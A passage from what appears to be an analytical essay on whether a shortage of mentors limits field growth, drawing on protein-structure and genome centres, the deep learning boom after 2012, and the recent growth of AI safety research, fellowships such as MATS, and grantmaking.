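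From 2010 NIH asked the centres to work more closely with biologists who needed particular structures, and in 2015 it ended the initiative. Citations are an imperfect measure of the value of data that people may use for decades. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, was later trained on the public archive that the centres had contributed to, although other laboratories had supplied most of it. The critics were probably right that the centres chose many proteins badly by the standards of the time, and the supporters were right that routine methods could produce sound structures cheaply.

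### What has to be in place first

A mentor normally helps a newcomer by choosing a question, finding a method, deciding what to do next and judging the result. People can work without a mentor only if somebody has dealt with all four in advance. Routinization therefore requires a settled question, an existing procedure, steps that people can carry out separately, and an output others can check.

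The Human Genome Project's question was unusually well settled. Critics disputed whether the sequence was worth the money, but everyone agreed on what a complete sequence would be, and nobody had to decide which bases were interesting. There was no such agreement about which structures the protein centres should solve first. But because each structure was easy to check, the centres could be highly productive while biologists still disagreed about whether the work was worth doing.

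Inventing the procedure takes experienced people away from other work, so a field short of mentors may find this condition the hardest to meet. Sulston and Waterston spent years on the worm before it made sense to hire dozens of people. Recruits hired at the start would have had no reliable procedure to follow and would have needed the individual guidance that routinization is supposed to replace.

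Steps are rarely completely separate. Whitehead found that the mixture of viruses and bacteria it used to copy DNA strongly affected how many gaps appeared when it reassembled the pieces. A technician who saw only one step could not have discovered this, so the centre still needed people who understood the whole process. Those people also had to agree quickly, and they switched to a better mixture within months.

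A field that hires many less experienced people has to trust them or have its experts review everything they do, unless it has a way to test their output. Sequencing centres could test a sample of files against an agreed standard. There is no comparable test of whether someone has picked a good research problem, and even experts may disagree about it for years.

Few young fields meet all four conditions, but many can routinize some of their work, as machine-learning researchers do with shared software and AI safety researchers do with standard tests. How much this helps depends on how much of mentors' time goes on work that technicians or machines could do. If the share is 60 per cent, routinizing that work lets the same mentors supervise up to two and a half times as much research. If it is only 10 per cent, they can supervise at most about 11 per cent more.

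## The deep learning boom

Machine learning has grown very fast since 2012, and its researchers can easily check much of their work by running a program on test data and counting its mistakes. Unlike the technicians at the genome centres, the people who joined the field chose their own problems and published their own papers, so its growth is a harder test of the claim that a shortage of mentors limits how fast a field can grow.

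Machine learning is the study of programs that learn from examples. The boom began in deep learning, a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. These networks are made of simple connected units and learn by adjusting the strength of the connections.

### A few unfashionable groups

In 2004 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to start a programme on neural computation. Hinton led it for ten years, according to CIFAR (2024), and Yann LeCun was another early member. Bengio later called 2004 "the worst possible time" to propose it, because most machine-learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks.

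Hinton taught in Toronto, Bengio in Montreal and LeCun in New York. Jürgen Schmidhuber ran another important group in Lugano, Switzerland. Perhaps a few dozen other people were supervising students on deep networks before 2012, though there is no agreed list. Others knew the basic techniques, since much of the work that Schmidhuber (2014) surveys in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* dates from before 2000, but many had moved on to other methods.

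Opinion changed in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the ImageNet challenge. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses per photograph. The Toronto network got 15.3 per cent wrong, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry.

Suppose 50 people could supervise deep learning research at that point, and their number then grew at the same rate as in the earlier doctoral example. By 2025 there would have been about 140 supervisors, with about 550 trainees.

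### How much the field grew

Three conferences publish much of the best-known research in machine learning: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Attendance at NeurIPS grew from 1,676 in 2012 to 13,000 in 2019 and about 26,400 in 2025, according to a conference fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025). NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, nearly all of them researchers, so the field must have at least that many people.

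The number of papers grew just as fast. The table combines the conferences' own figures with figures from Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics* and *ICML statistics* and from Wikipedia's *International Conference on Machine Learning*.

| Conference | Early year: submitted (accepted) | 2025: submitted (accepted) | 2026: submitted (accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 1,678 (414) in 2014 | 21,575 (5,290) | Not yet held |
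| ICML | 1,037 (270) in 2015 | 12,107 (3,260) | 24,371 (about 6,600) |
| ICLR | 67 (23) in 2013 | 11,603 (3,704) | 19,525 (5,355) |

The latest submission figures are a poor guide to the number of researchers, because AI tools have made it much easier to write a paper. Submissions to ICML doubled in a year. Submissions to the main computer vision conference grew by only 24 per cent, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026).

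The years from 2012 to 2019 are a better test. Attendance at NeurIPS doubled every 2.4 years, compared with nearly nine years in the doctoral example. If the number of mentors grew as fast as attendance, and the field trained its own people at the rate in that example, the growth equation implies that lateral entry added about 30 per cent to the number of mentors every year. That rate is plausible because many of the people at NeurIPS in 2012 were already experienced researchers who used other methods, and they only had to change method to become potential mentors in deep learning.

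### Researchers who changed method

The ImageNet challenge shows how quickly people switched to deep learning. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015), written by the organisers, reports that after the Toronto win, the vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep networks of the same general kind, as did almost all entries from the 36 teams in 2014. Nobody can train a doctoral student in a year, so most of these teams must have consisted of people who already did research, many of them in computer vision.

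Language researchers followed a little later. Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor already known for his work in statistical language processing, wrote in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015) that 2015 seemed to be the year when the "full force of the tsunami" hit the major conferences in his field. Physicists also joined, including Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist who later helped to lead *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The paper showed that a language model's errors fall in a regular way as its size, training data and computing power increase. Statistics is harder to count as a separate source of researchers because it already overlapped so much with machine learning.

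These are examples, and a proper test would need to count how many entrants came from each field. Still, the speed of the change in computer vision is hard to explain any other way. Vision researchers also knew which problems in their area were worth solving. They had to learn a new technique, but that is much quicker than developing research taste from scratch.

### Free software and courses

The technique also became easier to learn. To train a network, a programmer needs to know how a small change in each connection would affect the error. Researchers used to work out the formulas for this by hand, and often wrote their own code to run them on graphics chips. Free programs such as Theano, Caffe, TensorFlow and PyTorch took over most of this work, which reduced the time needed to train a new researcher, one of the terms in the growth equation.

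Courses went online at about the same time. Andrew Ng's machine-learning course attracted about 104,000 people in 2011, and 13,000 earned a certificate, as Ng and Jennifer Widom report in *Origins of the Modern MOOC* (2014). Hinton put his course online in 2012. Researchers still cite one of its lecture slides as the source of RMSProp, a widely used method for adjusting networks during training, because Hinton never published the method as a paper.

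Enrolment figures don't show how many of these students became researchers. Some indirect evidence comes from ICLR, which reported in a post about its 2027 rules that about 20 per cent of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. ICLR accepted these papers at about half the rate of the others. That implies an acceptance rate of roughly 15 per cent, so the conference probably accepted a few hundred papers with no author on the committee.

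Some of those authors will have had help from a supervisor not named on the paper, and others may have been experienced researchers from another field. Even so, the figures fit the weak form of the mentor-scarcity claim better than the strong form. People without an experienced co-author succeeded less often, but a fair number still succeeded.

### Benchmarks in place of a supervisor

A benchmark is a standard task with an agreed way of scoring results. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho describes the common task framework, in which competitors try to learn the same prediction rule from public training data and a referee scores each rule on test data the competitors can't see. Donoho thinks machine learning owes much of its success to this arrangement.

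For a newcomer, a benchmark does two of a mentor's jobs. It supplies a question that other people already consider worth answering, and it shows within hours or days whether an idea has worked. Someone who has trained fifty networks and seen their scores has had a lot of feedback, even if no senior researcher has looked at the work.

In 2012, the drug company Merck offered a prize for predicting how strongly different molecules would act on various biological targets. A team led by George Dahl, one of Hinton's students, won it with neural networks despite knowing little about the chemistry. The scores showed that these outsiders had something to offer, which a chemist might have needed months to judge.

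Scores on the ImageNet test images were a reliable guide to which ideas were better, although critics worried that researchers were learning to do well on those images without improving at the task itself. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new set of test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every program's accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. But the programs ranked in nearly the same order, and those that had improved most on the old photographs improved at least as much on the new ones.

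Good benchmarks take expert effort to create. Fei-Fei Li's group spent years on ImageNet and paid nearly 49,000 people online to label pictures. ImageNet met the conditions for routinization described in the previous section, and thousands of researchers could then use it without taking up any of the group's time.

### Company money and residencies

Companies also trained researchers themselves. In 2016 Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, began a one-year residency for people new to the subject. Jeff Dean, who led the group, wrote in *The Google Brain Team — Looking Back on 2016* (2017) that it chose 27 residents from more than 2,200 applicants and that they helped write 21 papers within seven months.

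Two of the early residents were Justin Gilmer, a mathematician, and Samuel Schoenholz, a physicist. In 2017 they published an influential method for predicting molecular properties with neural networks, with Gilmer as lead author. A year later Gilmer co-authored a paper led by another resident, Julius Adebayo. If Gilmer helped supervise that work, he went from newcomer to mentor in about two years, as the fellowship example assumes.

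But Gilmer already had a doctorate, and a programme that accepts about one applicant in 80 is weak evidence of how a typical newcomer would do. Residencies were also far too small to account for the field's growth. Even ten programmes of this size would have trained only 270 people a year, while attendance at NeurIPS alone was rising by thousands.

Company money mattered more through the jobs it funded. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. People who learned deep learning could expect to find work, unlike biomedical trainees after the NIH doubling, who faced a shortage of permanent posts. The prospect of a job gave both students and established researchers a strong reason to enter the field.

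Computing power was less of an obstacle at first than it later became. The Toronto group trained its 2012 network in under a week on two graphics cards made for computer games. Newcomers can still do some kinds of research on a similar budget, but only a few companies can afford to train the largest models.

Lateral entry is the best of the four explanations for where the early mentors came from. Software and benchmarks then let each mentor guide more people, and let many people manage with little guidance. The evidence can't show how much each of the four factors contributed, because they all appeared within a few years of one another.

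### Complaints about standards

Some researchers thought that the quality of the work was suffering. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised four habits:

- Authors presented speculation as if it were explanation.
- They reported an improvement without finding out what had caused it.
- They used mathematics to impress readers instead of to make an argument clearer.
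- They used technical terms loosely, or chose words that made a result sound more impressive than it was.

On the second point, Lipton and Steinhardt cited Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, who had tested several recent designs for language models against a much older one. When they tuned the settings of all the models carefully, the older design did best. Some of the progress that researchers had credited to the new designs had therefore come from better tuning.

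Lipton and Steinhardt named the field's rapid growth as one possible cause of flaws in machine learning papers. Newcomers may not know the existing terminology, so they are more likely to misuse it. Growth also gives each reviewer more papers and lowers the share of experienced reviewers. Lipton and Steinhardt thought that inexperienced reviewers were easier to fool with a spurious theorem, and that overworked experts might resort to a checklist.

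They offered this as speculation and didn't compare newcomers with anyone else. They took most of their examples from established researchers, including themselves, to avoid embarrassing junior authors. Their paper is good evidence that the four habits were common, but it can't show that people without mentors were mainly responsible for them.

### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested how consistent its reviewing is. In 2014 it had two separate committees review about a tenth of its submissions. They disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent, and one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

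In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. By then the conference received more than five times as many submissions, so a shortage of good reviewers should have made the decisions more arbitrary. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of the papers, and that a different committee would have changed about half of the accepted list.

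Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on about 37 per cent of them, and each would reject three quarters of the papers the other accepted. The real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

The comparison between the two years matters more for the mentor-scarcity claim. Reviewing was already unreliable in 2014, and seven years of very fast growth did not make it noticeably worse. Perhaps new authors quickly became adequate reviewers. Both committees may also have become less expert in the same way, and a consistency test wouldn't detect errors they shared.

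### Reviewing in 2025 and 2026

Both experiments took place before language models could write a plausible paper or review, and the strain has since become much more visible. Between 2025 and 2026, submissions to ICLR rose by 68 per cent but the number of reviewers rose by only 18 per cent, according to the conference's fact sheet (ICLR, 2026). The conference nearly doubled the number of area chairs, the more senior people who weigh up the reviews, from 823 to 1,634, but it is unlikely to have found 800 more people with the same level of experience in a year.

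In a retrospective on its reviewing, ICLR (2026) counts 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, or about four each. That was too many to check by hand, so the organisers ran two programs that detect machine-written text and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. They also found that many submissions cited publications that did not exist, and rejected every paper where they could confirm this. At least three people had to examine each suspect paper, which took more expert time.

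Then somebody exploited a bug in the reviewing website and published the names of authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR reset all scores to what they were before the discussion period and assigned each paper to a new area chair. It later found a relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance similar to that of earlier years.

ICML requires some authors to review other people's papers. In 2026 it found that 398 of these reviewers had broken its rules on using language models, and it rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2 per cent of all submissions (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). Another ICML post describes a vicious circle in which unreliable scores give authors more reason to submit borderline papers and hope for a lucky result, and these papers add to the reviewing load that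 made the scores unreliable.

The organisers of NeurIPS were more positive about 2025. They accepted 24.5 per cent of submissions, much as in earlier years, and their *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) concludes that on balance the decisions met the usual standard. The steady acceptance rate is weak evidence of this, because a conference can accept a quarter of its submissions whatever their quality.

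Of the four limits set out at the start, the capacity to judge is the one that clearly constrains deep learning. In explaining its 2027 rules, ICLR says that a fast-growing field has many more newcomers than experts, and that there may not be enough experts to read everything. It has therefore limited each person to one submission without a qualified reviewer among its authors. The conference wants to protect newcomers' chance of a fair review, but it is also limiting the time it spends on them.

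### Professors who left, and ideas that stayed

The boom also drew teachers away from universities. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students at the universities they left later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that students learned less about AI. The departures with the largest effects included those of tenured professors and deep learning specialists.

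This resembles what Waldinger found in German mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about research because the outcome was start-ups rather than papers. The professors also chose when to leave, so their departments may have been changing in other ways. Many continued to supervise interns and residents at their new employers. If they had stopped mentoring altogether, the field's growth could have slowed considerably. In the doctoral example, raising the share of mentors who stop each year from 3 to 8 per cent lengthens the doubling time from 8.9 years to about 13.

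Growth may also make it harder for good new ideas to get noticed. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited, and new papers were less likely to become highly cited. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 0.1 per cent of papers received 1.5 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7 per cent when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who can't keep up rely on well-known work.

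Deep learning only partly fits this pattern. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a new network design that replaced older designs in most language research within about three years. The first paper on it reported a clear improvement on a standard translation benchmark, so readers could see that it was worth trying without reading thousands of rival papers. Almost everyone has built on the transformer since then, perhaps because it has become the kind of settled canon that Chu and Evans describe, or perhaps only because nobody has found anything better.

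### Work without a benchmark

The number of deep learning researchers and their output grew much faster than the field's original mentors could have trained people. That counts heavily against the strong form of the claim that too few mentors limit a field's growth, at least where results are easy to check and trained people can come in from neighbouring fields. It gives much less reason to expect similar growth in research that has no agreed benchmark.

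Deep learning has some research of this kind. A benchmark score shows whether a network works but not why. Lipton and Steinhardt criticised four habits, three of which concern explanations, mathematics and language, which no benchmark tested. ICLR, discussing the poor taste of current AI systems in research questions, refers to a post about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability", mocking names for weak papers on theory and on interpretability.

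Research on saliency maps shows what can go wrong. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer. Researchers had proposed many ways to draw these maps, and often judged them by whether the maps looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced what a network had learned with random numbers and drew the maps again. Some popular methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so those maps could not have been explaining what the network had learned.

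The test was easy to run once somebody had thought of it. Adebayo was a resident at the time, so a newcomer can help create the checks a field lacks, although he worked with several experienced co-authors. Until such a check exists, a fast-growing field has to rely on experienced people both to train newcomers and to judge their work. It may still grow as fast as deep learning did, but it would take much longer to find out which new work was wrong.

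## How fast AI safety is taking people in, and what limits it

By headcount, AI safety has grown more slowly than deep learning did after 2012. The count that people in the field usually cite, from September 2025, puts the field at about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) in technical research and about 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. By the same estimate, the number of technical staff has been growing by 21 per cent a year, which would double it every 3.6 years. Attendance at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, doubled every 2.4 years between 2012 and 2019.

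The count covers 67 technical organisations and 49 others. Its compiler looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then guessed how many people there worked on safety. The count leaves out most people who study safety elsewhere, such as academics who think of themselves as machine-learning researchers. It may also be too low for the big companies, since it lists only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. A few errors make the count too high. For example, it includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, though perhaps only a quarter of them work on risks from advanced AI.

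The true number could be several times higher. Kairos and Constellation, which run AI safety training programmes, refer to "a few thousand researchers" and a few hundred people in other roles.

The growth rate is uncertain too, because the count gives each organisation its 2025 size in every year since it was founded. For example, it lists Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. This inflates the early years and makes growth look slower than it was. An earlier count by the same person found about 300 technical staff in 2022, which would mean growth of 26 per cent a year since then, but some of that rise is due to the later list being more complete.

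### Papers have grown much faster

A count of AI safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine-learning conferences, suggests far faster growth. A language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 and picked out those on AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
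| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose more than sevenfold between 2023 and 2025. If the number of technical staff grew by 21 per cent a year, it would have risen by less than half over the same period.

The two counts differ mainly because they cover different people. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a visible link to a known AI safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text had one. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links, but most of the growth still came from researchers outside the organisations in the headcount. Many were presumably machine-learning researchers who took up a safety topic, much as computer vision researchers took up deep learning after 2012.

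They don't necessarily do the same work as the safety organisations. Nearly 300 of the papers are about adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them), which machine-learning researchers studied long before they called it AI safety. Several safety organisations work on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, but only nine of the papers are about it. Much of what the safety organisations write never goes to a conference.

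Whether AI safety is growing quickly therefore depends on who is counted. The number of people who publish on safety topics has grown several times faster than the field's own mentors could have trained them. The number who work on safety full-time has grown steadily but not unusually fast, and a shortage of mentors could be one reason it hasn't grown faster.

### Two thousand fellows a year

Plenty of people want to work in AI safety. Kairos and Constellation count about 20 research fellowships and expect them to train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants.

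The field seems unable to employ all of these fellows. If technical staff grow by 21 per cent a year, other staff grow by 30 per cent (the rate in the same headcount), and a tenth of all staff leave each year, organisations need about 390 new people a year. That is one job for every five or six fellows. If the field is three times as large as the headcount, there is about one job for every two. Some people also do more than one fellowship, so there are fewer job seekers than fellowship places.

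MATS is the largest programme that gives each fellow a mentor. It announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026, its biggest group so far (*Summer 2026*). About 2,200 people applied, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, and over 80 per cent of fellows get an extension of 6 to 12 months.

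The number of mentors has risen much faster than the number of fellows. Rocket, Gil and colleagues give the figures for summer 2023, and MATS gives those for the following winter.

| Programme | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

If mentors were the scarcest resource at MATS, we would expect each to take more fellows, not fewer. MATS also accepted only 27 per cent of the mentors who applied for its winter 2026 programme. But mentors may give the programme less time in 2026 than they did in 2023, and some now belong to research groups that supervise fellows jointly. MATS may also have rejected mentors for not being good enough, in which case good mentors could still be scarce.

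MATS says 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 now work on AI safety or security, and 10 per cent co-founded a start-up in the field. Some of the 80 per cent are independent researchers living on grants. A few alumni have gone into work that makes AI more capable, including two at Anthropic who work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

These results reflect MATS's selection as well as its training. In *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, MATS staff wrote that choosing applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable than training even a fast learner from scratch. When a 2025 survey asked alumni how the programme had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor (*MATS fellow selection*, section *Where do MATS alumni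 go?*). A good part of what mentors provide is therefore evidence that someone is worth hiring. Employers could in principle get that evidence in other ways, but skills that depend on a mentor's guidance are harder to get elsewhere.

### The case that mentors are the limit

The main evidence for a shortage of mentors is still the interviews that MATS carried out in late 2025, in which organisations complained that they had too few senior people to supervise juniors. MATS has a stake in the answer, and its donors include Coefficient Giving, probably the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The interviews covered few governance organisations, so they are weaker evidence about policy work than about technical research.

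Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, made a similar case in early 2026 in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. (The host has donated to MATS, which sponsors the podcast.) Kidd said that organisations had money and wanted to hire, but that once a team reached a certain size, it mainly considered whether each candidate was good enough to justify the extra management. Teams therefore look for people who can soon lead others. Kidd also said that applications to MATS were growing by 40 to 70 per cent a year and the field by only about 25 per cent.

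That gap shows that something is holding the field back, but the cause could just as well be a shortage of jobs, managers or good applicants as a shortage of mentors. Kidd mentioned employers' high standards and perhaps a lack of founders. He estimates that applications to mentor are growing by about 50 per cent a year, twice as fast as the field.

Some of his other figures are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on how many people one senior researcher can supervise. He said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, and that one person there had 18 people reporting to them. Nobody can teach 18 beginners closely, so the team must be hiring people who need little teaching. One company can recruit people trained elsewhere, but a whole field can do that only by drawing on other fields. The team's growth may even make mentors scarcer elsewhere.

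### What the growth equation implies

The growth equation makes it possible to ask how many fellows would have to become mentors for the field to grow as it has. In the earlier fellowship example, each mentor supervises four fellows for six months, fellows begin to mentor 18 months after they finish, and 10 per cent of mentors stop each year. Growth of 21 per cent a year means that r is 0.191. The left side of the equation is then 0.291, and the delay factor over two years is 0.683, so the share of fellows who must become mentors is:

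q = 0.291 ÷ (8 × 0.683) = 0.053

About one fellow in 19 would need to have become a mentor. This assumes that the number of mentors has grown at the same rate as the total number of staff. If staff have grown faster, even fewer fellows need to have become mentors, but each mentor now has more people to look after.

The answer depends heavily on the number of fellows per mentor, which at MATS is now 1.2 instead of 4, and on how soon fellows can mentor others. Assuming they can do so two years after starting is optimistic if research taste takes long to develop, so the table also shows what happens if they need five years of research after the fellowship.

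| Share of fellows who must become mentors | Ready 2 years after starting | Ready 5½ years after starting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 fellows per mentor | 5% | 10% |
| 1.2 fellows per mentor | 18% | 35% |

The lower row's requirement is probably too high, because MATS's mentors took four fellows each in 2023 and presumably could again. The top row's requirement looks easy to meet. *Where do MATS alumni go?* doesn't report how many alumni supervise other people's research, which would settle the matter. The nearest substitute is the 10 per cent who co-founded start-ups, since founders usually direct other people's work, though not always research. Other alumni must have become mentors without founding anything. But MATS is more selective than most fellowships, so the share of alumni who become mentors may be lower elsewhere.

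A second calculation does not require a guess at the number of fellows per mentor. If a quarter of the field's 1,100 staff are mentors, there are 275 of them. To grow by 21 per cent a year and replace the 10 per cent of mentors who stop, the field needs about 85 new mentors a year. By the time the fellows of 2026 have had two years to develop, it will need about 125 a year, equal to 5 to 6 per cent of those fellows. If the field is twice as large as the headcount, the share is 10 to 12 per cent.

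The field could have grown faster than it did with the mentors it had, unless fellows hardly ever become mentors or take much longer than two years to do so. In the fellowship example, where 15 per cent of fellows become mentors, the field would grow by 52 per cent a year. If fellows did five more years of research before mentoring, it would grow by 26 per cent a year, which is close to the actual rate. A shortage of mentors could therefore explain the field's growth rate, but only if people need roughly a doctorate's worth of experience before they can supervise.

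### More money than grantmakers can spend

Money has become much less scarce. Until recently, all AI safety grantmakers together gave out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), lukeprog, who hires grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, wrote that the organization expected to direct about $1 billion to AI in 2026 from its main donor alone. He added that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions into AI safety and governance over the next several years.

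The $1 billion was a forecast, and much of the money philanthropists have set aside has not reached anyone. As lukeprog explains, too few people can judge proposals or find founders for new projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and if Coefficient Giving hires one fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. At an assumed cost of $300,000 per person, $1 billion would pay for about 3,300 people for a year, three times the headcount. Grants also pay for computing, but many safety researchers work for companies that don't need grants, so money can hardly be what limits the field as a whole.

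Several commenters on the post doubted that grantmakers were the limit either. The blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and asked why Coefficient Giving hadn't given it to them. lukeprog gave three reasons, of which only the last is a shortage of grantmakers: some organisations wanted money from other sources, some could use more but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and others were waiting for someone to review them.

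Marcus Abramovitch argued that about 50 grantmakers serving some 1,400 staff should be manageable, since each has only 28 people to fund. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that finding founders and helping them start new organisations takes far longer than reviewing applications. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, wanted evidence that this approach works before accepting that the field needs more people to do it. His request is fair, because if the field mainly lacks strong projects, a grantmaker might do more good by running one.

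Coefficient Giving extended its deadline because it had too few applications, but eventually received more than 1,500, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted. Explaining why it doesn't hire more of them, lukeprog says that his organisation often hires grantmakers straight from university, but can take only so many before it needs more experienced managers. A shortage of mentors therefore partly explains the shortage of grantmakers, even though the organisation does no research.

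More money can also go into pay and equipment, as it did in defence research. Between its autumn 2026 and winter 2027 programmes, MATS raised its monthly stipend from $5,000 to $6,400 and doubled the computing budget for technical fellows to as much as $16,000 a month. These increases may attract better applicants, but by themselves they don't raise the number of people trained.

### Founders, managers and other staff

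Kairos and Constellation think the hardest people to find are generalists, their term for people who can run a programme, manage a team, recruit staff or start an organisation. From their own experience and conversations with about 30 senior people, they report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A generalist vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five have the basic competence, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims.

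They also point out that about seven fellowships train people for such work and will produce around 300 fellows in 2026, compared with more than 2,000 from the research fellowships. By their own figures, though, the field employs a few hundred people in these roles and a few thousand researchers, so each group has very roughly one fellow for every person already working. The number of qualified applicants is better evidence, but it is anecdotal, and "qualified" depends on how much knowledge of AI safety an employer requires. One hiring manager elsewhere in the field routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed good enough to advance. In the same post, Kairos and Constellation were also announcing a new programme for generalists.

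If they are right, adding mentors would help less than it seems, because researchers need organisations to work in. The 2024 interviews in *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* support this. Small organisations rarely wanted people managers, but badly needed them as they approached 20 staff. A good manager can take over scheduling, hiring and much of the day-to-day supervision, which gives senior researchers more time to discuss research.

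Kidd says that the field strongly needs founders, and each new organisation creates jobs. But he also says that founding a research organisation takes a great deal of research experience. People with that experience could also be mentors, so the shortages of founders and mentors may both come from a shortage of experienced researchers. At first, a new organisation adds to the demand for experienced people, because its founder has to supervise its first recruits.

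Experienced people from other fields could fill some of these gaps, but they describe AI safety as hard to enter. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. Others met employers who could not judge experience gained elsewhere, or who said that former government staff were too fond of rules. Those who got in easily have less reason to complain, so these accounts may exaggerate the problem. Still, phage research and deep learning found many of their early mentors among people from other fields, and slow hiring would make this source less useful to AI safety.

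### Jobs that outsiders cannot get

MATS heard in its interviews that internal headcount rules limit hiring at some of the largest employers. Companies that build advanced AI also need people to turn safety research into product changes without making a model worse at coding or following instructions. They usually give this work to their own engineers, who already know the systems. More mentors at outside fellowships would do little to open up these jobs.

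MATS didn't say how many organisations had such limits, so the number of missing jobs is unknown. The limits can't apply everywhere, since Kidd says some company teams are growing fast.

### Empty places and the top tenth

AI safety fellowships have far more applicants than places, according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, yet many reportedly leave some places unfilled. The claim about unfilled places comes from unpublished research, and it isn't clear whether these programmes had spare mentors or only spare desks and stipends.

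In summer 2026, MATS mentors seem to have found more applicants worth considering than the programme could take. After they ranked the applicants, MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. The figures don't show whether places, money or the mentors' own time set the limit.

Programmes with empty places must believe that the next person on their list would not be good enough, but MATS's data suggest they can't be very confident of this. *MATS fellow selection* compared fellows' applications with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. In three groups of fellows, the applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the differences in ratings. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but had almost no relation to how well fellows then did.

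These figures understate how useful applications are, because MATS has ratings only for the people it accepted. Applications may still be good at ruling out the weakest candidates. But the choice among candidates near the cutoff seems to depend a lot on chance, so filling an empty place with the next person on the list would probably lower quality only slightly.

Kairos and Constellation would still question how much the field would gain, because they think additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially those outside the top 10 per cent. They offer no measurements, but their view is plausible if a few results account for most of the field's value. Some people who know MATS well also believe that the typical fellow has become weaker, or less concerned about the dangers of AI, as the programme has grown. But mentors' average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four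 successive groups, and they rated roughly 25 to 35 per cent of fellows in each group as high quality. Mentors may have adjusted their expectations to the fellows they had, however, and a rating of someone's project is weak evidence of why that person chose the field.

Even if most of the value does come from the top tenth, MATS's experience suggests that nobody can reliably recognise those people from their applications, so programmes can't train only them. A programme that wants the best researchers has to admit many people and have someone supervise them for long enough to find out who is good.

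## Ways AI safety is trying to grow with few mentors

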